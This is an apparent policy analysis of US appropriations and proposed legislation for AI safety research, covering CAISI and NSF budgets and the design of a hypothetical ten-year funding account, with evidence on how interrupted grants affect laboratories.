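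House appropriators cut the laboratories slightly more than the President proposed and gave CAISI $15 million, only about half of what he requested. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) directs NIST to use an unspecified part of that money for new grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify a chip's location. If the grants took $5 million, the centre would have no more for its other work than Congress allowed it in 2026.

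The committee also wants NIST to publish both guidance on the security risks of open-source AI models and a framework for testing and monitoring AI systems, each within 180 days, but it sets aside no money for either.

Appropriators could have funded the other $13 million of CAISI's request if they had wanted to. The full request is less than 0.04 percent of the House bill's $77.3 billion, and the same bill gives NIST 18 times as much for earmarks as for the centre. A tight subcommittee allocation was an obstacle to meeting NSF's targets, but it does not explain the small sum for CAISI.

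The centre has neither sum for now because NIST is funded by the stopgap law. That law probably also rules out a new programme such as the chip grants.

### Whether favour for AI extends to safety

President Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's (NSF) overall budget by 57 percent in 2026, but not its AI funding. His request of $655.2 million for AI was 3.1 percent more than NSF had planned to spend on it in 2024. AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from 7 to 17 percent, and funding for everything else would have fallen by 61 percent. NSF requested $655.2 million for AI again for 2027.

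These figures are a poor measure of funding for safety research. The 2026 request would have cut NSF's computing directorate by 65 percent, to $346 million, so at least $309 million of the AI money must have been for other parts of the agency. There it could pay for chemists using AI as well as for people studying AI itself. Because NSF counts AI spending across all its fields, the total can stay the same while the kind of research it funds changes.

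In the overview of its 2027 budget request, NSF says the AI money would support research, education, computing infrastructure, data and test beds. It gives the goals as American leadership, scientific discovery, innovation and economic growth, and does not mention safety in that passage. A short overview cannot list everything NSF funds, but this one suggests which purposes the agency thought would appeal to the White House and Congress. The 2026 request would have cut CyberCorps scholarships for training in security, a neighbouring field, by about two-thirds.

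The request for CAISI is better evidence that the administration will pay for safety work. Testing commercial models for chemical and biological threats is safety research even if it goes by another name, and the administration offered few other parts of NIST more money. In January 2026, White House science director Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

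So the administration probably favours the parts of safety research that bear on national security, such as misuse and the abilities of Chinese models. There is much less sign that it favours research on keeping AI systems under human control. A university group working on that problem would have to compete for general funding from the NSF, whose budget the President has twice tried to cut by more than half.

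The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists AI as a whole among the strategic research fields that its bill supports at NSF and NIST.

### The schedule of 2020

Congress has already authorized multi-year funding for AI research once, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covered NSF, NIST and the Energy Department through fiscal year 2025. The act was part of the same defence law that first authorized the semiconductor programmes.

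A National Science Foundation table of current authorizations lists $1,004.8 million for NSF under this law in 2024 and $1,055.1 million in 2025. The table lists these sums under a pilot programme of quick grants for fast-moving topics, but they are almost certainly the act's totals for AI research at NSF, because a billion dollars a year is far too much for a pilot.

NSF planned to spend $635.6 million on AI in 2024, 37 percent below the authorized level. Its whole budget was 42 percent below its CHIPS and Science Act target that year, so AI did only slightly better than the agency as a whole, even though both parties were calling AI a national priority. The AI shortfall may be larger than 37 percent, because NSF's figure may include work that the act did not cover.

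The AI schedule also grew slowly by NSF's standards, rising 5 percent between 2024 and 2025. The CHIPS and Science Act's target for NSF had risen 32 percent the year before. Even so, appropriations for AI did not reach the authorized level.

Congress later appropriated money years ahead for the semiconductor programmes in the same defence law. No comparable appropriation followed for AI research.

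The schedule of authorized AI funding then ended, and NSF's table lists no authorized amount for 2026. The President's request for that year would have left AI funding 38 percent below the last authorized level. The lapse did not force NSF to stop any work, but supporters of AI research no longer had an official figure to cite.

The CHIPS and Science Act did not replace it. Although AI is one of the act's key technology areas, NSF's breakdown of the targets has no line for AI or AI safety, while graduate fellowships, mid-sized equipment and cybersecurity scholarships each have their own. Any safety research at NSF therefore came under the general research targets, and nobody can calculate a separate shortfall for it.

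### Proposals for longer-term funding

The bills of 2026 concentrate on CAISI. The table shows what each proposal would authorize for the centre.

| Proposal | Date | Sum for CAISI | Fiscal years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | April | $10 million | 2027 | $10 million |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June | $100 million a year | 2027–2029 | $300 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | June | $20 million a year | 2027–2032 | $120 million |
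| Amendment to that act (withdrawn) | June | $100 million a year | 2027–2032 | $600 million |

Every sum in the table is an authorization of appropriations, though press coverage can obscure this. The draft Great American AI Act would only allow later Congresses to provide the center with $300 million, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would "give the center a $300 million budget".

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that draft. It would establish CAISI in law and have it evaluate AI systems, monitor progress in AI and write voluntary guidelines. It would also let the centre pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. This may matter as much as the money, because the centre has to compete with AI companies for the same people.

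The objections were to other parts of the draft. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups opposed its plan to block many state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some Republicans feared that its regulation would hold back innovation. The largest multi-year sum that a bill has proposed for the centre therefore depends on agreement about who may regulate AI, which is much harder to settle than whether to fund AI testing.

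A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), avoided that dispute. It would add the centre to the 2020 AI law and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the bill on June 18. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

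Obernolte called the centre's $20 million a year "insufficient" for everything it would have to do and offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed. But he wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

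Babin, the committee's chairman, thought the wrong figure might endanger a bill with unanimous support, even though authorizing $100 million would not itself have provided any money. Supporters of a stronger commitment, such as mandatory funding, would have to persuade the same members to actually spend money.

The lower figure could even do harm, because an authorized amount serves as a maximum and $20 million is $8 million less than the President requested for 2027. An appropriator who wanted to refuse the full $28 million could cite the new law. The sum would also stay the same for six years, so inflation would reduce its value while the systems the centre has to test become more capable.

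On the other hand, $20 million is close to what appropriators seem willing to provide. A month earlier, the House committee had approved up to $15 million. The authorized $20 million is a third more than that, while $100 million would be nearly seven times as much. Congress also came closer to fully funding NSF's smaller authorized increases than its large ones.

A law would make it harder for an administration to close CAISI or change its mission. Unlike the energy research agency ARPA-E, CAISI does not need a law to get started, because it already has staff and a small budget.

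The protection this gave safety research would depend on the duties in the law. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from two Republicans and two Democrats, gives the centre 17 functions. They include adversarial testing of AI systems and safeguards against their use in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but also listing occupations for AI training and studying how the government could use AI against fraud. An administration could spend most of the centre's budget on work like the last two and still follow the law.

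Lieu's bill is more specific about safety. It would require the centre to support research that assesses and reduces safety risks "across several timescales", which could include risks that today's systems do not yet pose. But it authorizes money for only one year, at the centre's 2026 level, and makes the centre itself "subject to the availability of appropriations". The bill would expire six years after enactment.

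University researchers would gain more from another bill, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 in June. It would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, worried that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The resource supports AI research in general, so a strict definition of safety funding would exclude it. But safety researchers outside the companies need expensive computing to study large models, and shared access to it could help them more than a small grant.

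## A worked design for a ten-year AI safety research account

Suppose Congress decides to spend an extra $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in all, on an AI safety research programme that already has base funding of $100 million a year. Both figures are invented, and the base is larger than any funding Congress now clearly labels as AI safety research. Congress could enact this promise in at least four ways, and the amount that reached researchers would vary widely depending on which it chose.

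### Four ways to enact the same promise

The simplest law would authorize appropriations of $100 million a year and provide no money. Each later Congress would have to find the $100 million within a subcommittee's allocation. Such a law is easy to pass, partly because its official cost estimate shows no effect on the deficit. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3743, Supporting the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health* (2021) puts that bill's effect on the deficit at zero and separately lists $29 million over five years as spending subject to appropriation. Estimates of spending subject to appropriation assume that Congress will provide the full amount authorized. For the 2015 Cures bill, that estimate was $106.4 billion over five years, most of it for NIH's whole budget, according to AAMC's *CBO Issues Cost Estimate*.

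In year one, Congress would schedule ten transfers of $100 million each into a Cures-style account. The money would stay locked until later Congresses voted each year to release it, and those appropriations would be exempt from spending limits. In 2016, the Congressional Budget Office did not count the Cures transfers as new spending and listed them only in a note to its table. Once Congress appropriates the money, the exemption covers both the permission to spend it and the cash that follows. For NIH in fiscal year 2019, the exemption covered $711 million in permission to spend and $465 million in cash, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2018).

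With an advance appropriation, Congress would enact all ten payments at once, and each would become available at the start of its fiscal year. Later Congresses would not have to vote to provide the money, though they could rescind it. Budget offices normally count the money in the year it becomes available, so without an exemption each payment would use up $100 million of a future subcommittee's allocation. Congress avoided this for the semiconductor programmes by labelling their money as emergency spending, which would be hard to justify for a ten-year research plan. The programmes' research money also covered only five years.

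A mandatory programme would pay $100 million every year until the law expired or Congress changed it. The Congressional Budget Office would count the full $1 billion as new spending at the outset, and Congress would normally have to offset it. In the House's 2015 Cures bill, the mandatory research funds cost $9.2 billion, and the bill as a whole needed $10.9 billion of savings, mostly from selling oil, according to CRFB's *Changes Make Cures Bill More Responsible*. The law would need careful wording. CRFB's *$12 Billion Cures Bill Advances in House* explains that the budget office had scored an earlier version of the Cures bill as discretionary spending that needed no offset, apparently because of a drafting error. For 2023, Congress declined to adopt a $12 billion mandatory proposal for pandemic preparedness, according to the Congressional Research Service.

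The Land and Water Conservation Fund, which buys public land and supports outdoor recreation, has operated both with and without mandatory funding. By law, $900 million a year goes into the fund, mostly from offshore oil and gas leases, but until 2020 Congress had to appropriate the money before anyone could spend it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Great American Outdoors Act (GAOA)* (2026) finds that from 1965 to 2020 the fund's programmes received $900 million or more in only two years, and less than half that in most years. More than $22 billion built up unused. A 2020 law made the funding mandatory, and the full $900 million has been available every year since 2021.

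Support for the fund may also have grown by 2020, so the new design may not explain all of the improvement. But the old fund was much like a Cures-style account without the exemption, since it had a dedicated balance and needed an annual vote. Congress released all of the Cures money but did not release $22 billion of the conservation money, so the exemption probably mattered much more than the account itself.

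### What would arrive

NSF received 83, 58, 54 and 49 percent of its funding targets in the first four years of the CHIPS and Science Act. The table applies those rates to the first four years of the authorization and 49 percent to years five to ten.

| Design | Assumption | Ten-year payments (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | NSF's delivery rates | 538 |
| Cures-style account | Congress releases every payment | 1,000 |
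| Advance appropriation | No rescission | 1,000 |
| Advance appropriation | Congress rescinds everything after year four | 400 |
| Mandatory programme | No change in the law | 1,000 |
| Mandatory programme | Automatic cuts take 5 percent a year | 950 |

The last row reflects a real risk. The 2020 law also set up a mandatory fund to repair national parks and other public land. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Great American Outdoors Act (P.L. 116-152)*, the fund's $1.9 billion for 2022 was subject to sequestration.

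The NSF rates are not a forecast, because they fell mainly as the targets kept rising while NSF's budget barely moved. Congress might fund a level authorization at a steadier rate. The rates also include the budget NSF already had, so the closer comparison for a promise of extra money is the increase the act authorized above NSF's 2022 budget. Congress provided about a third of that increase in 2023 and almost none afterwards. At those rates, the authorization would bring about $40 million over the decade instead of $538 million.

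Dedicated money can displace a programme's base funding. When the BRAIN Initiative's payment from the Cures account jumped in 2023, Congress cut the programme's base by 80 percent of the increase. A cut in the same proportion here would reduce the base from $100 million to $20 million, and the programme would gain only $20 million a year, or $200 million over the decade. If Congress then cancelled the payments after year four and left the base at $20 million, the programme would receive $400 million less over the decade than if Congress had promised no payments.

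The 80 percent figure comes from one programme in one year, when its payment almost tripled. Over the ten years, BRAIN lost about 63 cents of base funding for each dollar from the account. At that rate, the invented programme would gain $370 million. A small base also limits the possible loss. If the base were the $55 million that NIST now has for AI research and measurement, appropriators could cut no more than that, and the programme would gain at least $45 million a year.

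### Clauses that protect the base

Most laws against displacement bind the people who spend the money. The Cures Act's opioid programme requires states and tribes to use their grants for activities that "supplement" what they already do. The *Great American Outdoors Act* (2020) forbids agencies to use the repair fund "to supplant discretionary funding" for routine operations, maintenance and construction. Agencies have to obey that rule, but appropriators can still give them less for routine maintenance. Supporters of ARPA-H, the health research agency within NIH, had no such clause to cite for its 2026 budget, and in a letter published by the AAMC they asked appropriators to fund it in a way that "supplements, rather than supplants" NIH's money.

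A law cannot stop a later Congress from cutting base funding, but it can make the cut trigger a loss of other money. Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration fees that help fund its reviews of new medicines. A provision quoted by the FDA requires the agency to refund the fees unless Congress appropriates at least as much for its salaries and expenses as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. A second condition requires the agency to spend a minimum amount from its appropriations on drug reviews. If Congress cut the agency's funding below these minimums, the agency would lose about $1.2 billion a year in fees.

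The floors are too low to matter much. In 2023 the first was $1.43 billion, and Congress appropriated $3.53 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. Congress could have cut the appropriation by 59 percent without reaching that floor. A higher floor could be dangerous for AI safety research. If the account stopped paying whenever the base fell below $100 million, opponents could stop the payments by cutting the base. AI safety research has few defenders as influential as the drug companies, which have a strong interest in keeping the FDA's review system running.

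The spending-cap law's treatment of grants that help unemployed people find work is a better model. The law exempts only the amount above $117 million from the cap, and it limits the exemption to $33 million in 2019, rising to $83 million in 2021 (Budget Counsel, 2018). The White House budget office's definition of such exemptions, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Adjustment for wildfire suppression*, also allows for conditions that require "a base level of funding".

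For the invented account, the rule would exempt only the funding that the whole programme received above $100 million. The table compares this rule with the Cures rule, in millions of dollars.

| Appropriators' choice | Programme total | Counted against limits, Cures rule | Counted against limits, above-base rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the base at 100 and release 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Cut the base to 20 and release 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 |

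The cut frees $80 million for other programmes in the bill under the Cures rule, but nothing under the above-base rule. In 2023 the above-base rule would have exempted only the $212 million of BRAIN's $680 million that exceeded its old base of $468 million. Appropriators would have had no budgetary reason to cut the base.

The rule would not stop a Congress that wanted to spend less on the programme or was willing to amend the law. It also requires a base that budget officials can identify, so the programme would need its own line in the appropriations act.

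### What unstable funding does to research

The best evidence on interrupted funding concerns the R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory. Scientists must renew it every four or five years, and the renewal sometimes arrives late. *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) used transaction records from 31 universities to compare laboratories that waited more than 30 days with those that waited less.

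Interrupted laboratories with only one such grant spent 52 percent less over a 16-month period and 96 percent less in the worst month. They took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending steady. NIH may delay projects it considers weaker, which could bias the comparison, though Tham argues this matters less for spending than for publications. The publication estimates were too imprecise to show whether research output fell.

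Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked university records to tax and earnings data in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*. In laboratories with one R01, a funding interruption raised the probability that a worker had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent. About half of those workers appear to have left permanently. The effects were largest for trainees, and the researchers found none in laboratories with several grants.

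The upheaval of 2025 also hit junior researchers hard. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors are especially exposed because they often depend on a single grant. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026) counts 2,291 NIH projects that the government cancelled and 1,534 more that it froze. Oliveira et al. caution that their data cannot establish the later effects.

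*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. These are intentions, and respondents may have misremembered their earlier views, but the changes are large.

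Evidence of lost output is harder to find. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compares economists at universities that rely heavily on federal money with economists elsewhere. It finds no extra fall in research output at the dependent universities. Economists there made less use of words that federal officials had flagged as politically sensitive, even in papers without federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. The drop in word use was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the comparison classified authors only by their own university. Economists need fewer staff and less equipment than most laboratories, so their output may fall less when grants stop.

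Short grants can change which projects scientists attempt. In the interviews and comments collected in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, most researchers who discussed grant length thought short funding periods endangered long-term work. One disagreed, arguing that people work harder when they are expected to produce regular results.

AI safety researchers may respond to a gap in public funding differently from biologists, because they could move to AI companies, where some would continue similar work. But university groups that depend on one grant would have the same trouble as biology labs paying staff while they waited for new funding. The account could cover these gaps at low cost. If it supported 200 four-year grants at $500,000 a year each, about 50 would end every year. Paying all 50 groups for three extra months would cost $6.25 million, or about 6 percent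 of the annual payment.

### Schedule and renewal

If the law sets payments that rise to a peak and then fall, research will be interrupted when they fall. If Congress divided the $1 billion in the same proportions as the Cures payments, the programme would receive $226 million in year seven, enough for about 450 grants, and $26 million in year nine, enough for about 50. Equal payments of $100 million a year would support 200 grants throughout.

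Even a level schedule ends suddenly. If the agency pays for four-year grants one year at a time, it has to make its last new awards in year seven to finish them all by year ten. After that, its annual commitments fall each year by a quarter of the year-seven amount. To match this decline, the account would provide about $118 million a year for seven years, then $88 million in year eight, $59 million in year nine and $29 million in year ten.

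Funding each grant in full when it is awarded would let the program taper off without uneven annual appropriations. At $2 million for a four-year grant, each year's $100 million pays for 50 new grants. The number of active grants rises to 200 in year four, stays there through year ten, and then falls by 50 a year until the last ones finish in year thirteen. A later Congress would also have less unspent money to rescind, although the administration could still terminate grants.

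New applicants would get nothing after year ten under either arrangement, so Congress should decide on renewal well before then. Waiting risks a gap in funding like the one in the repair fund for public land, which received its maximum of $1.9 billion every year from 2021 to 2025 before deposits stopped. A House draft to replace it, the U.S. Congress' *Great American Outdoors Act 250* (2026), is dated May 29, 2026, eight months after the last funded year ended. The President's 2027 budget and a Senate bill also proposed extensions.

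Supporters of renewal could not easily show that the fund had worked. The maintenance backlog at the four main land agencies grew from $25.8 billion in 2020 to $45.2 billion in 2025. The agencies had changed how they estimated the backlog, and many repairs take years to finish, so the Congressional Research Service calls the fund's effect unclear. An AI safety account would need agreed measures of success from the start, such as how many researchers it trained and whether AI developers adopted the tests it paid for.

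The law could require a review in year six, before the last full round of annually funded grants, but it could not force Congress to act on the review. Drug fees have the best renewal record among these examples. Congress authorizes them for five years at a time, and the current authorization is the seventh since 1992. Both the FDA and the companies would suffer if the fees lapsed, so Congress has a reason to renew them on time that it might not have for a research account.

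### Inflation, offsets and deadlines

At 2.5 percent inflation, the tenth payment of $100 million would buy what $80 million buys in year one, and over the decade the programme would lose about a tenth of its purchasing power. Raising the payment by 2.5 percent each year would prevent this and bring the total to about $1.12 billion. A formula tied to actual inflation, like the one for drug fees, gives better protection, but fixed increases let budget officials know the exempt amount in advance.

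Inflation can erode a budget increase, as NIH's history shows. Congress doubled the agency's budget over five years, and its purchasing power peaked in 2003. Sekar finds that this purchasing power then declined fairly steadily for more than a decade. In 2023 NIH's budget, excluding ARPA-H, was still worth 1.8 percent less than in 2003.

In the Cures Act, the offset determined the payment schedule year by year. A new law could instead match total savings to total payments over the decade, if fiscal conservatives accepted some savings that arrived after the payments. The $1 billion needed is less than a sixth of the savings in the Cures Act.

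In setting the spending deadline, drafters have to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of a pocket rescission. If officials withhold a no-year payment for two years, it loses about 5 percent of its value to inflation, whereas a successful pocket rescission cancels the whole payment. No-year money therefore seems safer for this account, provided the law separately requires the agency to award, say, 90 percent of each payment within two years. If the agency failed to do so, GAO or a court would have a specific violation to cite, though researchers might still lack the right to sue.

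### Fixing the sum and reviewing its uses

AI may change too fast for any ten-year plan. If Congress had written one alongside the Cures Act in December 2016, it would have settled the details almost six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers might have spent years on questions about systems that few people still built. The Cures Act was rigid in this way. It gave NIH 180 days to send Congress a work plan covering all ten years and did not require NIH to revise the plan.

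Congress can instead fix the sum and review its uses every year, as it does with the conservation fund. The President proposes how to divide the $900 million, and appropriators may change the division. For 2026, President Trump proposed using $387 million, or 43 percent, for overdue maintenance. The total stayed at $900 million, but Congress put none of it towards that maintenance and provided more for buying land than he had requested.

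This arrangement lets the President decide how to divide the money when Congress does not. The full-year stopgap for 2025 did not divide it, so the administration did. If the law defined the purpose of an AI safety account loosely enough, an administration in that position could spend the whole $100 million on helping businesses adopt AI.

Fixed shares would limit that power. The repair fund's law gives the National Park Service 70 percent and divides the rest among four other agencies. Neither appropriators nor the President can change those shares when they divide the money each year. An AI safety law might reserve half of its money for university research and a quarter for government testing, leaving the last quarter for each year's priorities. Congress would do better to review broad topics than individual grants. Committee hearings on the repair fund have discussed how evenly its projects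 are spread across the country, which would be a poor basis for choosing research.

Yearly review solves only part of the problem, because the right amount of funding may change along with the right topics. If the field needed $500 million in year five, the account would still pay $100 million, and appropriators might treat that payment as a reason not to add more. If the field needed less than $100 million, the account would still pay the full amount. At this scale, funding somewhat too much research is probably a smaller mistake than losing trained staff. The year-six review could adjust the amount, but that would make the last four payments less certain.
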